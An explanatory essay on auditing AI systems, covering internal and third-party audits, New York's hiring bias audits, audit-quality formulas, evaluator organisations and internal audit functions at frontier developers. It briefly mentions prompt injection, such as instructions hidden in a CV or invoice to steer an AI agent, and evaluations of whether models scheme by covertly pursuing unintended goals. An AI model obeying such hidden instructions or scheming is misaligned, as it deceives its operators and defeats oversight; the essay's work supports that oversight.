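# Internal and Third-Party AI Audits: Independence, Expertise and What Makes Outside Auditing Work

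## What an AI audit is and who carries it out

An AI audit is a structured check of whether an AI system, or the company behind it, meets a stated requirement. The practice takes its name and much of its method from accounting, where auditors examine a company's books so that investors and lenders can rely on figures they cannot check themselves. Customers and regulators who have to trust an AI system face a similar problem, because its developer knows far more about it than they do, and many of the important details are confidential or take an expert to interpret.

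A company's own staff or outsiders can audit an AI system. Staff know the system best but have reasons to judge it kindly, while outsiders can judge it more freely but often have less access to it. New York City now requires an outside audit for hiring software, and the European Union requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have one every year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that developers of the most capable AI models have typically given outsiders access under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public.

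### The parts of an audit

An audit starts from a claim, such as "this tool does not disadvantage women", and a criterion for judging whether the claim holds. The auditor gathers evidence and gives an opinion on whether it satisfies the criterion.

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, for example, requires a "bias audit" of automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. The central measure is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 400 of 1,000 male applicants and 300 of 1,000 female applicants for interviews, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.75. Tests for employment discrimination commonly use a threshold of 0.8, which this tool fails to meet.

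Suppose the employer then hires 100 of the men and 85 of the women. The ratio counted by hires is 0.85, so the tool passes. Someone has to decide which count is appropriate, and much of the auditor's opinion consists of such judgments. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) work at BABL AI, a firm that performs these audits. Their paper, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, sets out criteria for the New York law that require the auditee (the company or body under audit) to justify its choice of count, data and demographic categories. Under these criteria, the auditee must also show that someone with power over changes to the product is accountable for bias, and that it has assessed the tool's risks. The law itself explicitly requires only the calculation, and it sets no pass mark.

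An auditor can test an AI tool directly or check tests the auditee has run. Lam and colleagues built their criteria around checking, partly because they think auditors who do their own testing lack the distance to judge it. They concede that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping, which seems important because an auditor who never tests the tool depends heavily on what the auditee chose to test.

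### Evaluation, red teaming and impact assessment

People often use "audit" to describe other work that uses the same techniques. Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Calculating the impact ratio is an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when someone compares the result with a criterion, checks where the data came from and signs a conclusion. An "evaluator" is an organisation that tests AI models or reviews safety practices, whether or not its work is a full audit.

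Red teaming is adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system misbehave. A red team working on the hiring tool might hide instructions in a CV to see whether the tool ranks it first. In *Assessing AI*, a report for the US nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) points out that the term covers two quite different exercises. One is an open search for unforeseen harms, which needs a wide mix of testers who are free to try whatever they choose. The other is a test of whether a particular safeguard works, which needs specialists and a fixed protocol. If a law requires "red teaming" without specifying which kind, the company can choose between them.

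An impact assessment identifies whom a system might hurt and how badly. For the hiring tool, it might produce a ranked list of concerns, such as harm to applicants with career gaps or to applicants whose disability affects how they perform in a video interview. Lam and colleagues distinguish this from an audit because the output is open-ended. It doesn't include a pass or fail result that a customer or regulator could act on.

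An audit should provide assurance, meaning justified confidence in a claim based on evidence that someone has checked. Some auditors grade the level of assurance by how much they could see and test.

### Models, systems and companies

An audit can examine a model, a deployed system or a company's governance. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes a scheme by Mökander and colleagues that treats these as separate audits to run alongside each other. A model audit examines the trained model and its training data. A system audit, which Mökander and colleagues call an application audit, examines the product people use, including the model, its interface, its filters and the people who act on its output. A governance audit examines how the company makes decisions, for example who may access a model and who can stop a release.

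An audit of the hiring tool's model alone would miss disparities that its interface creates. In a case Lam and colleagues describe, the interface splits candidates across several pages, and recruiters mostly contact those on the first page. The model's scores could differ only slightly between two groups, but the page break could turn that difference into a large gap in interviews.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole system or company from a test of one component. They want audits of frontier AI (general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best) to cover the whole organisation, including its information security and the models it uses only in-house, since a model can do harm without being released to the public. But in practice, most measures for responsible AI are narrower. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which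 over 57% targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system.

### First, second and third parties

A first-party, or internal, audit is done by the auditee's own staff. A second-party audit is done by a body with a business interest in the auditee, such as a customer or a contractor. A third-party audit is done by an outside body with no stake in the result.

Writers disagree about whether an auditor paid by the developer can be independent. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on EU audit rules, counts only organisations with no contractual relationship to the developer as third parties. A consultancy that the developer hires is a second party, however scrupulous it is. Lam and colleagues accept a paid auditor as independent if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest, as is normal in financial auditing. But they don't consider it an audit in the conventional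 sense when outsiders probe a system without formal access, whereas *Addressing the regulatory gap* treats audits by researchers and civil society as vital. Under that paper's definition, a journalist who tests a hiring tool from the outside is a third-party auditor, and a paid audit firm with good safeguards is not. Lam and colleagues would accept the firm as independent but would not count the journalist's test as a conventional audit.

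This matters because much of the existing scrutiny comes from people without contracts. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes an emerging network of outside overseers that includes regulators, academics, civil society groups, investigative journalists and specialised law firms.

Bogen describes two audits of hiring tools that show how much paid outside audits can differ. The hiring company HireVue retained the audit firm ORCAA to examine its video-interview assessments. HireVue released the report, but readers had to accept a legal agreement to see it, and the report did not disclose how much influence HireVue had over the wording. A rival, pymetrics, had academics audit its tool. It paid through a research grant to their university before they delivered results, and it had no right to edit the findings except to protect proprietary information. The academics published the contract and budget,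 but other scholars still criticised them for an apparent conflict of interest.

### Scope and independence

Bogen's answer to this muddle is to stop sorting audits into boxes and place each one on two scales. The scale for scope has four rough stages:

- Exploratory work looks for any harm at all, with no fixed list.
- Structured work goes through a set list of harms, such as the rights in a human rights treaty.
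- Focused work studies one harm in depth, usually with several methods.
- Specific work measures one thing against a defined metric or requirement.

Independence is a matter of degree. It depends on how much the auditee controls which systems the reviewers examine, what questions they may ask and what they may publish, and on whether they hope for more work from the auditee or similar companies.

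| Activity | Scope | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| A company's open-ended red teaming before release | Exploratory | Low |
| A company's own check against a set list of harms | Structured | Low |
| The HireVue and pymetrics audits | Specific | Moderate |
| A bias audit under New York's hiring law | Specific | Moderate to high |
| An academic's field study of how predictive software affects poor communities | Focused | High |
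| An academic comparison of error rates in face-analysis products on the market | Specific | High |

Bogen explicitly classifies the company red teaming and the New York audit in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk about the framework. The other rows apply her definitions to examples from her report. She declines to rank the kinds of audit. The New York audit produces numbers that a regulator can compare across companies, but it would be a poor way to discover a new form of discrimination. The in-house red team can look for unexpected problems while there is still time to fix them, whereas outsiders with no ties to the company usually cannot get access before launch. The auditor's independence and skill still affect how far anyone can trust a result.

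Bogen mentions the work of METR, an outside organisation, in her discussion of low-independence efforts. Being outside the company does not by itself make a reviewer independent, and METR had made much the same point about its own work.

### The organisations that do this work

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. Apollo Research is an evaluator best known for testing whether models scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that builds tools for examining how AI models behave. AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute) tries to make audits of frontier developers standard practice. Miles Brundage, who led the writing of *Frontier AI Auditing*, works there. The AI Evaluator Forum is a membership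 body for evaluation organisations.

Two of the main evaluators are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, does so for the US Department of Commerce. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by the two found safety problems that developers then fixed.

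Very little of this work is an audit in the full sense. After METR tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, many people described it as an auditor. In May 2024 METR replied that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything, and that the tests were informal pilots or research collaborations. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right or duty to share its findings outside the companies. Nobody had formally committed to using the results to decide whether to release the models.

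METR also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. Its GPT-4 testers, then part of the Alignment Research Center, could not fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks) and never had the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI wrote in its own documentation that a reliable judgment of the released model's risky abilities would require both kinds of access. Of the four parts of an audit, METR's work included some evidence but no agreed criterion and no opinion that outsiders could rely on.

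METR's role has since grown. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a new line of work, regular assessments of loss-of-control risk in partnership with AI companies, and METR now also lists incident investigations among its activities.

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, divides these activities into two kinds. Some outsiders generate facts, for instance by testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. Others analyse evidence, much of it supplied by the company, and judge what it implies about risk. Shlegeris puts the dangerous-capability tests of METR and the UK institute in the first kind and METR's review of an Anthropic risk report in the second. He thinks the skills differ enough that it is not obvious one organisation should do both, and he finds it strange that papers such as *Frontier AI Auditing* treat them as one activity. A full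 audit needs both, but the definition does not require the same people to do them.

### How many published "audits" are audits

A scoping review by Davis and colleagues, a survey that maps what a body of literature contains, gives some idea of how loosely researchers use the word "audit". From 4,259 documents, they kept 58 on AI audits that look beyond the model to its connections with other components, people and systems. Of these, 38 (65.5%) proposed or conceptualised an audit approach rather than applying an existing one. Over half specified no explicit auditor role, and only 44.8% used the word "auditor". Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

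These figures are weak evidence about commercial practice, where some audits, such as those under the New York law, must have an independent auditor. The search ended in November 2024 and covered mainly academic databases, and the reviewers chose to include proposals. But the review fits the pattern in METR's statement, in which people used the label well before the arrangements that would justify it existed. Nearly three-quarters of the documents took an internal approach, and Davis and colleagues suggest one reason is that company insiders already had access to the data and the model.

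## Why audit quality depends on both expertise and independence

An auditor can fail by missing a problem or by finding it and not reporting it. Linda DeAngelo's *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981) covers both failures by defining audit quality as the probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and also reports it. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, lists this as one of the two most cited definitions in accounting research. The other, from DeFond and Zhang, equates higher audit quality with greater assurance that the client's financial reporting is good. That definition is less useful for working out why an audit failed.

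DeAngelo's definition fits on one line:

Q = d × r

Here d is the chance that the auditor discovers an existing problem, and r is the chance that the auditor reports it after discovering it. Expertise mainly raises d, and independence mainly raises r. The formula doesn't assume that discovery and reporting are unrelated, because r covers only problems the auditor has found.

Expertise and independence multiply to determine audit quality, so strength in one can't make up for having none of the other. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues, 2016) found support for the hypothesis that a company's internal audit department monitors financial reporting effectively only if it is both competent and independent.

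Q does not count false alarms, so an auditor who flagged every system as dangerous would get a perfect score. Q also depends on reputation. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) quotes DeAngelo's full wording, which defines Q as the market's assessment of the probability. Investors can judge a large accounting firm by decades of work, but AI evaluators have short records, so what their readers believe about Q could be far from the truth.

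### A worked example

Suppose an AI model has a dangerous flaw, which counts as reported only when someone outside the company hears of it. The values of d and r below are hypothetical.

| Arrangement | d | r | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Outsider | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Insider and outsider working separately | | | about 0.50 |
| Outsider with inside knowledge | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
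| The same outsider, if closeness lowers r | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

The insider and the outsider have similar scores, but the insider's score improves more with a higher r and the outsider's with a higher d. Raising the insider's r by 0.1 adds 0.08 to Q, while raising the insider's d by the same amount adds 0.04. For the outsider, an extra 0.1 of r adds only 0.03, while an extra 0.1 of d adds 0.09.

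If the two work separately, the flaw stays hidden only when both fail. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − (0.68 × 0.73), or about 0.50. This assumes that their successes are statistically independent, so that one auditor's failure tells you nothing about the other's. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give the formula for reviewers whose failures have a correlation of ρ. Writing f₁ and f₂ for the two chances of failure:

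Pr(both fail) = f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂))

With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both fail rises from about 0.50 to 0.60, and the pair's Q drops to 0.40. Some correlation is likely even between people who never speak to each other, because people tend to find the same problems hard. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

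An outsider with inside knowledge, such as an evaluator who works inside the company, does better than two separate audits if r stays at 0.8. If closeness to the company cuts r to 0.5, Q falls to 0.35. This arrangement beats the plain outsider only if r is above about 0.39 (0.27 divided by 0.7), and beats the two separate audits only if r is above about 0.72. A company could therefore show that its embedded evaluator outperforms an outsider with poor access, even though two separate audits would have been better.

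### Who hears the finding

The value of r depends on the audience. An internal red team might report 90% of what it finds to management but only 5% to the public. If d is 0.8, Q is 0.72 for management and 0.04 for the public, even though the team did the same work. Saying that an auditor reports problems therefore means little without specifying who receives the reports.

METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude had this problem because its non-disclosure agreements put its r close to zero for everyone outside the companies. Independence from the companies would not have raised it.

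Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that insiders often have the knowledge needed to uncover wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied all reported frauds in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that detection did not depend on the usual watchdogs (investors, auditors and the securities regulator). In the working-paper version, employees detected 19% of cases, industry regulators 16% and the media 14%. Those with an explicit mandate to look for fraud discovered only 35% of cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on company accounts, and slightly more than half afterwards.

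The sample contains only frauds that came to light, so it can't be used to estimate d or r. But it suggests that an insider's r can change. Dyck and colleagues found that financial rewards for exposing frauds against the government affected detection without increasing frivolous lawsuits, and they thought extending such rewards to corporate fraud would help.

### Whether expertise really costs independence

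The last row of the example assumes that auditors become less willing to criticise a company as they learn more about it. Whether they do depends on which kind of expertise they gain, since people use the word for skill, access and knowledge of a particular system.

Skill is the general ability to test AI systems, which an auditor can carry from one auditee to the next. It doesn't obviously reduce independence. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories and found that less experienced or less trained teams reported fewer violations. If skill did make these auditors less independent, the effect was too small to cancel out its benefit.

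How access affects an auditor's independence depends on who grants it. An auditor whose access can be withdrawn by the auditee has a reason to stay on good terms with them. A legal right to inspect removes most of that reason. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) note in *Public vs Private Bodies* that a public body can insist on seeing evidence that a private firm might have to negotiate for.

Unlike training, knowledge of the system usually takes time with the auditee. Short and colleagues found fewer reported violations when an individual auditor had audited the same factory before. In the same data, training was associated with more reported violations, which is a good reason to consider training and familiarity separately. A count of violations can't show whether a returning auditor notices fewer violations or reports fewer of the ones they notice.

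DeAngelo gives a financial reason why familiarity might lower r. In Simunic and Stein's reconstruction, the first audit of a client costs more than later ones because the auditor has to learn how the client works. Audit firms competing for a client therefore bid below cost in the first year and expect to recover the money in later years. This gives the client bargaining power even if nobody behaves corruptly, because it can threaten to leave before the auditor earns the expected profit.

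DeAngelo thought that large audit firms had a defence against this pressure. A firm that covers up for one client risks losing its others if the truth comes out, so a firm with many clients has more to lose. Simunic and Stein were sceptical, because nobody had then demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing and they found DeAngelo's link between a firm's size and its chance of discovering a problem very vague. Later evidence supports DeAngelo's argument about reputation. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) reports that auditors were more conservative with larger clients, not more lenient as one might have expected. Among companies in possible financial distress, larger clients were more likely to receive a public warning that they might not survive.

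Reputation may not protect an AI evaluator in the same way. There are few frontier developers, so an evaluator that loses one as a client may lose a large share of its possible work. Its remaining clients may also prefer a lenient evaluator. Reputation only disciplines an auditor if failures come to light and some of the people choosing auditors care about them.

The shortage of experts is another reason to think that expertise and independence trade off. Stein and colleagues use salaries as a rough measure of how rare a skill is, citing two salary sites that list deep-learning engineers at $150,000 and $182,000 and financial accountants at $85,000 and $95,000. If most people who can evaluate a frontier model have worked for a developer or hope to, they have friends and career prospects there no matter who pays for the audit. Stein and colleagues list future employment by the auditee as a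 threat even to the independence of government inspectors.

The opposing case is that most of these pressures depend on terms that someone could change without making the auditor less skilled. A law or contract could guarantee access, fix the auditor's term so that the auditee can't end it early, and make auditors wait before taking a job with a company they have audited. Someone other than the auditee could also pay the auditor, which an experiment with pollution auditors in India tested directly.

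This case seems mostly right about access and repeat business, but it is weaker on the shortage of experts, since contracts can't create experts quickly. The shortage needn't be permanent, though. Stein and colleagues report that public bodies in other fields have historically built the competence they needed, even when competing with private employers for staff. Technical specialists make up more than 70% of the relevant auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration.

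Familiarity seems to be the hardest part of the trade-off to remove, because rotating auditors limits social ties and shared assumptions but also loses what the auditors have learned. Written evidence can partly solve this by passing on some of the insider's knowledge without years of contact. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by the US government's telecommunications agency, calls for both kinds of evaluation and suggests that outsiders could make internal assessments one of the main things they verify. This works only to the extent that the company shares those assessments. An outsider who reads nothing else may also inherit the insider's blind spots, making both more likely to miss the same problems.

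### Who audits in other industries

Stein and colleagues approach the choice of auditor as a balance between independence and efficiency. They describe four types of auditor, in idealised form:

| Auditor | Pressure on independence | Expertise | Access to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Faces public scrutiny, but politics and future jobs can interfere | Can build it if the public cares about the risk | Legal mandate and security clearances |
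| Private auditor appointed by a public body | Does good work to win reappointment, but may sell the auditee other services | Specialised experts | Depends on clearance |
| Private auditor chosen by the auditee | Has a reason to be lenient to win repeat business | Specialised experts | Depends on clearance |
| Internal auditor | Shares the company's pressure to cut costs and release products | Knows the product best | Usually the fullest |

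Public bodies and the auditors they appoint can't expand as quickly as a private market. A regulator that does every audit itself may delay products or fail to check them thoroughly enough.

Stein and colleagues examined how governments balance expertise and independence in nine auditing regimes, eight in the United States and one in the European Union for large online platforms. They divided each audit into three stages, which were developing the standards, collecting evidence and judging it. Regulators take part in all three for nuclear cybersecurity, aircraft safety, medical software and large online platforms, and in two for defence contractors' cybersecurity. For power-grid cybersecurity, radio devices, company accounts and securities ratings, regulators help develop the standards, but others collect and judge the evidence.

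Regulators tended to be more involved in auditing industries that scored high on what Stein and colleagues call criticality. Criticality combines the possible harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risk, the cost of checking a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information involved. Regulators were also more involved in markets with few companies, since there are fewer audits to do. For example, a regulator can inspect each nuclear plant but would struggle to test every new radio device.

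Nuclear cybersecurity shows one way to use insiders' ability to detect problems without relying on their willingness to report them. Government inspectors and the operators' own staff both collect evidence, but only public bodies judge it. Operators can still withhold evidence, so the arrangement works best when inspectors can also look for themselves.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in AI tests that concern critical risks, need access beyond ordinary queries and expose sensitive information. They would leave most governance and security audits, and standard benchmark tests, to private firms under public oversight. They estimate, by scaling from the staffing of other regulators, that a jurisdiction the size of the United States might need hundreds of government auditors. The estimate assumes a US AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024 and would rise as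 the industry grows.

The study is better evidence of what governments have chosen than of what works. Stein and colleagues say they do not measure effectiveness, and they assume that a regime works well when the type of auditor suits the conditions. Their measures are also rough. They gauge uncertainty partly by the number of pages in international standards, and they concede that their cut-offs between high, medium and low are somewhat arbitrary. With only nine cases, changing a few cut-offs could change the results considerably.

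### Grading independence on three counts

So far, independence has affected only r, the auditor's willingness to report. When the auditor uses AI, independence can also affect d, the auditor's ability to detect problems. Suppose a company's AI agent checks invoices, and an auditor checks that agent's work with another agent built on the same model. A hidden instruction that fools the company's agent will probably fool the auditor's agent too, however honest the auditor is.

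Ghanem and Al-Bander published a protocol in September 2026 that grades this kind of audit from 0 to 3 on three kinds of independence. Principal independence concerns who controls and pays the auditor. Substrate independence concerns the technology the auditor's AI shares with the auditee's, including the model, tools, safety filters and hosting. Evidence independence concerns who could have altered the records undetected.

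| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, tools, filters and hosting | The AI agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team with the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, filters or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records with an outside witness, which expose later changes |
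| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data | Records from an environment whose hardware certifies which code ran, which also exposes records faked at the start |

In Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme, an audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. They reason that someone who wants an undeserved clean report only has to defeat one protection. An auditor appointed by a regulator gets 3 for principal independence, but the overall grade is 0 if the auditor runs the auditee's model on the auditee's unverified account. The substrate grade can't exceed 1 if either side won't disclose what its AI is built on.

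To explore what the grades imply, Ghanem and Al-Bander multiply the chance that the auditor catches a fault by the chance that the auditor reports it, and set the result to zero if the records contain no trace of the fault. This is close to DeAngelo's formula with discovery split into two parts. They set the reporting probabilities at 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0 for principal grades 1 to 3. Like most figures in the model, these are assumptions and don't come from audits.

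In the invoice example, an internal team with a second agent from the same model family catches 9.9% of the faults that the first agent missed and that left a trace. Multiplying by 0.6 for reporting lowers this to 5.9%, and reasonable changes to the assumptions move it between 2.0% and 15.7%. An outside firm that uses the same model family and better records reaches 8.9% for the kinds of fault it handles worst. An internal team with different technology and fully certified records reaches 51.6%. On these assumptions, changing the auditor's technology helps far more than hiring an outside auditor.

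Adding more AI auditors is a poor substitute for using different technology. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which the verdicts of nine AI judges from seven model families amounted to roughly two independent votes. The judges were evaluating text, so the figure may not apply to audits, but it should make people wary of counting each agent as an independent opinion.

Using the lowest grade as the overall grade can rank a weaker audit above a stronger one, because a 2 for evidence and a 2 for principal independence may not represent equal protection. The internal team that reaches 51.6% gets an overall grade of 1, since its reporting line hasn't changed. An audit with 2 on every count gets an overall grade of 2 but catches and reports only 45.8% of the faults it handles worst. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this and want audit reports to publish all three grades. They still prefer the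 minimum to an average because, across the 64 possible grade combinations, an average overstated an audit's worst-case performance in 92% of cases, compared with 27% for the minimum.

Current rules mostly concern the principal. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that New York's hiring law defines an independent auditor without mentioning shared technology or the integrity of evidence. The EU's AI Act provides for either an internal check or a check by an outside body for some high-risk systems, which likewise settles only who does the checking.

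## How internal audit works in an AI company

"Internal audit" can mean any first-party audit, such as a one-off review of a model by the company's own staff. But in corporate governance, it means a permanent team that checks how well the company manages its risks and reports to the board of directors. Most listed companies have such a team. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the companies building the most advanced AI should have one too.

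### The three lines

Companies with an internal audit team often divide responsibility for risk between three "lines". Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, works out what they would look like at an AI developer:

- The first line builds and sells the products and manages their risks. At a research lab, responsibility would start with the leads of individual projects and end with an executive such as the chief scientific officer.
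- The second line consists mainly of the risk, legal and compliance teams, which advise the builders and challenge their decisions.
- The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of both and reports to the board.

Suppose a lab wants to know whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks. The research team runs the tests. The risk team asks whether the tests were hard enough and whether the safeguards match the results. Internal audit asks whether the risk team would have noticed if the tests had been too easy.

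The head of internal audit reports to the board because internal audit reviews the managers who run the company. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, who may tell them what they want to hear. According to Schuett, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how much to trust that report. The board can also replace the chief executive, so it can act on a finding that the chief executive would rather ignore.

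OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. Some directors reportedly felt he had withheld important information. Schuett doubts anyone can tell whether an audit team would have changed the outcome, but uses the case to show how much can depend on what a board knows.

Schuett found no frontier developer that seemed to have an internal audit team, based on public information up to 2024. Large technology companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet had them, but these teams often neglected AI's risks to society.

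### An internal AI audit, stage by stage

Much of the later work on internal AI audits builds on *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020). The paper uses "internal audit" in its looser sense, for an audit by a dedicated team of employees while a product is still in development. Its process, called SMACTR, has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection.

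| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the product is for and whom it could harm | Ethical review and social impact assessment, based on the product team's requirements and stated principles |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, and how | Map of the people involved, overview of the system, interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Gather the development records and identify gaps | Audit checklist, "model cards" describing each model, "datasheets" describing its training data |
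| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results, chart of risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles | Plan for fixing problems, design history file, summary report |

Raji and colleagues illustrate the process with a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. During scoping, the worst outcome seems to be an unhappy customer. During mapping, the auditors start a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists each way a product could fail and what would follow. They find that the booth could exclude some autistic people and people from cultures with different norms about smiling.

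The auditors then collect the documentation. If the product team never wrote a datasheet for the training data, the auditors may be able to require one. Here, the datasheet shows that only about 22% of the faces belong to people over 46. In testing, the auditors try images chosen to confuse the model and confirm that it works less well for some groups. Finally, they agree on fixes with the engineers, such as more varied training data and a screen that asks customers before switching the feature on.

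The other example is a tool that screens reports of child abuse. A missed case could leave a child in danger, and a false alarm could separate a family. The audit might lead the company to cancel the project, which is much easier before launch than after.

The process is better at finding problems than at deciding what to do about them. The auditors judge the product against the company's own principles, so vague principles make the audit easier to pass. Raji and colleagues also don't specify how equally a model must perform across groups to pass. The auditors report their findings to the company's leadership and product teams, and the process gives them no separate route to the board if those people disagree.

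### Designing an audit team for a frontier developer

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue that by December 2025 outsiders were testing particular models and safeguards, but there was little evidence that anyone was checking whether frontier developers' wider controls worked. They wrote partly to inform guidance on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks signatories to make the board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance about how they manage systemic risk. The paper compares design options using professional standards and existing research, and has no results from an AI company that tried them.

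An audit team first has to decide what to examine. It could check whether the company's tests reflect what its models can do, whether its security and monitoring work, or whether the right people approve releases. Auditing models requires the scarcest specialists, and the findings go out of date fastest because users keep discovering new ways around safeguards. Auditing governance costs less and the findings last longer, but a company can have excellent written procedures that nobody follows. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented its risks and incident-handling policies, yet it left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

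Gomez and colleagues then compare three ways to staff the team:

| Staffing | Main advantages | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| In-house | Employees know the company, and sensitive data stays inside it | Outsiders may not trust the findings, and few people know both AI and auditing |
| Co-sourced (an internal audit head brings in outside specialists) | Combines inside knowledge with outside skills, and the most sensitive material can stay with employees | Responsibility for findings and fixes can become unclear |
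| Outsourced | Quick to set up, with established methods | Sensitive data has to leave the company, and the provider may also want to sell it consultancy |

One view is that a frontier developer gets the most flexibility from an internal audit head who can call on outside specialists. A company can also change its arrangement as it grows. Between 2018 and 2024, the British bank Monzo moved from outsourced auditing to a mix of in-house and outside auditors, and then to largely in-house auditing.

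Co-sourcing does more to solve the skills problem than the independence problem, because the company still chooses and pays the specialists, which makes them second parties. Gomez and colleagues say that it strengthens "perceived independence", and readers may overestimate an audit's independence because a respected outside name is on it.

#### How often to audit

Across industries, companies typically audit high-risk areas every year and low-risk areas every two to three years. Gomez and colleagues cite estimates that training compute for frontier AI doubles about every six months and that major models come out roughly every 110 days. An annual audit of a model's safeguards could therefore be about three releases out of date before the next audit starts.

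One proposal is to keep annual audits for governance and other slow-moving controls, and to audit the riskiest areas more often after an incident or an unexpected jump in capability. The internal audit team could also carry out rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks. That is roughly a third to a half of a 110-day release cycle, so the company would have to plan for the review or delay the release. Automated checks of logs and access controls can run continuously, but someone has to audit those checks too.

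#### What the auditors can see

Under professional standards, internal auditors should have unrestricted access to whatever they need. At an AI company, that could include a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Anyone who stole a copy of the weights would have the model. To limit this risk, Gomez and colleagues would give general auditors policies and procedures, and have technical specialists examine weights and test results in a "clean room", a secure environment from which nobody can export data. If the company still withholds necessary evidence, the auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what they could not check.

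#### Auditors from the safety team

A company's safety staff are the obvious people to recruit as internal auditors, but they may have designed the controls they would be auditing. Gomez and colleagues would require a cooling-off period during which new auditors do not audit their former work. They take the idea from banking supervision and do not say how long the period should last. External auditors face similar rules when they move to or from a client.

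How long auditors should wait before reviewing a control they helped build probably depends on how long the control stays in use. A one-year wait does little good if the company still uses the same safeguard, because the auditor would still be judging their own design. A permanent ban, with outside specialists doing those reviews, would be simpler, but in a small field it could rule out most of the people who understand the control.

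### What insiders see that outsiders miss

Raji and colleagues wrote in 2020 that outside auditors could see only a model's outputs, whereas employees could also examine its training data and earlier versions. Some outside evaluators have since negotiated more access, which has reduced the employees' advantage.

Insiders have a more durable advantage in learning how people actually work. They can interview engineers, read incident reports and find out which procedures staff skip near deadlines. In a hypothetical finding from Gomez and colleagues, the company deleted its records of an incident under its normal retention rules before anyone investigated. An outsider who read only the incident policy would probably have thought it was fine.

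Insiders can also see what happens before a release. Companies first use their most advanced models in-house, and during that time staff could misuse the models or the models could cause harm on their own. Gomez and colleagues found that outside assurance mostly doesn't cover this period.

Even with these arrangements, auditors may not see everything. Schuett summarises criticisms of the three lines model at banks, including that risk teams saw only what the business chose to show them and sometimes didn't realise it. An AI audit team that relies on the risk team's files would miss the same information.

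### Where internal audit breaks down

Internal audit slows AI developers down, and they have strong reasons to move quickly. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work on GPT-4 before releasing it. Schuett thinks an internal audit would plausibly have found flaws in some of the risk assessment methods and could have delayed the release by weeks or months. Managers who expect such a delay may press auditors to hurry. Several companies have promised to pause development if their safeguards are inadequate for a model's abilities. A pause would be very expensive, so the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate.

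Reporting to the board reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. Schuett cites research showing that senior managers find informal ways to influence internal auditors, and that auditors sometimes side with the managers they are supposed to check. An auditor who hopes to become a manager at the same company has a reason to avoid conflict with its current managers.

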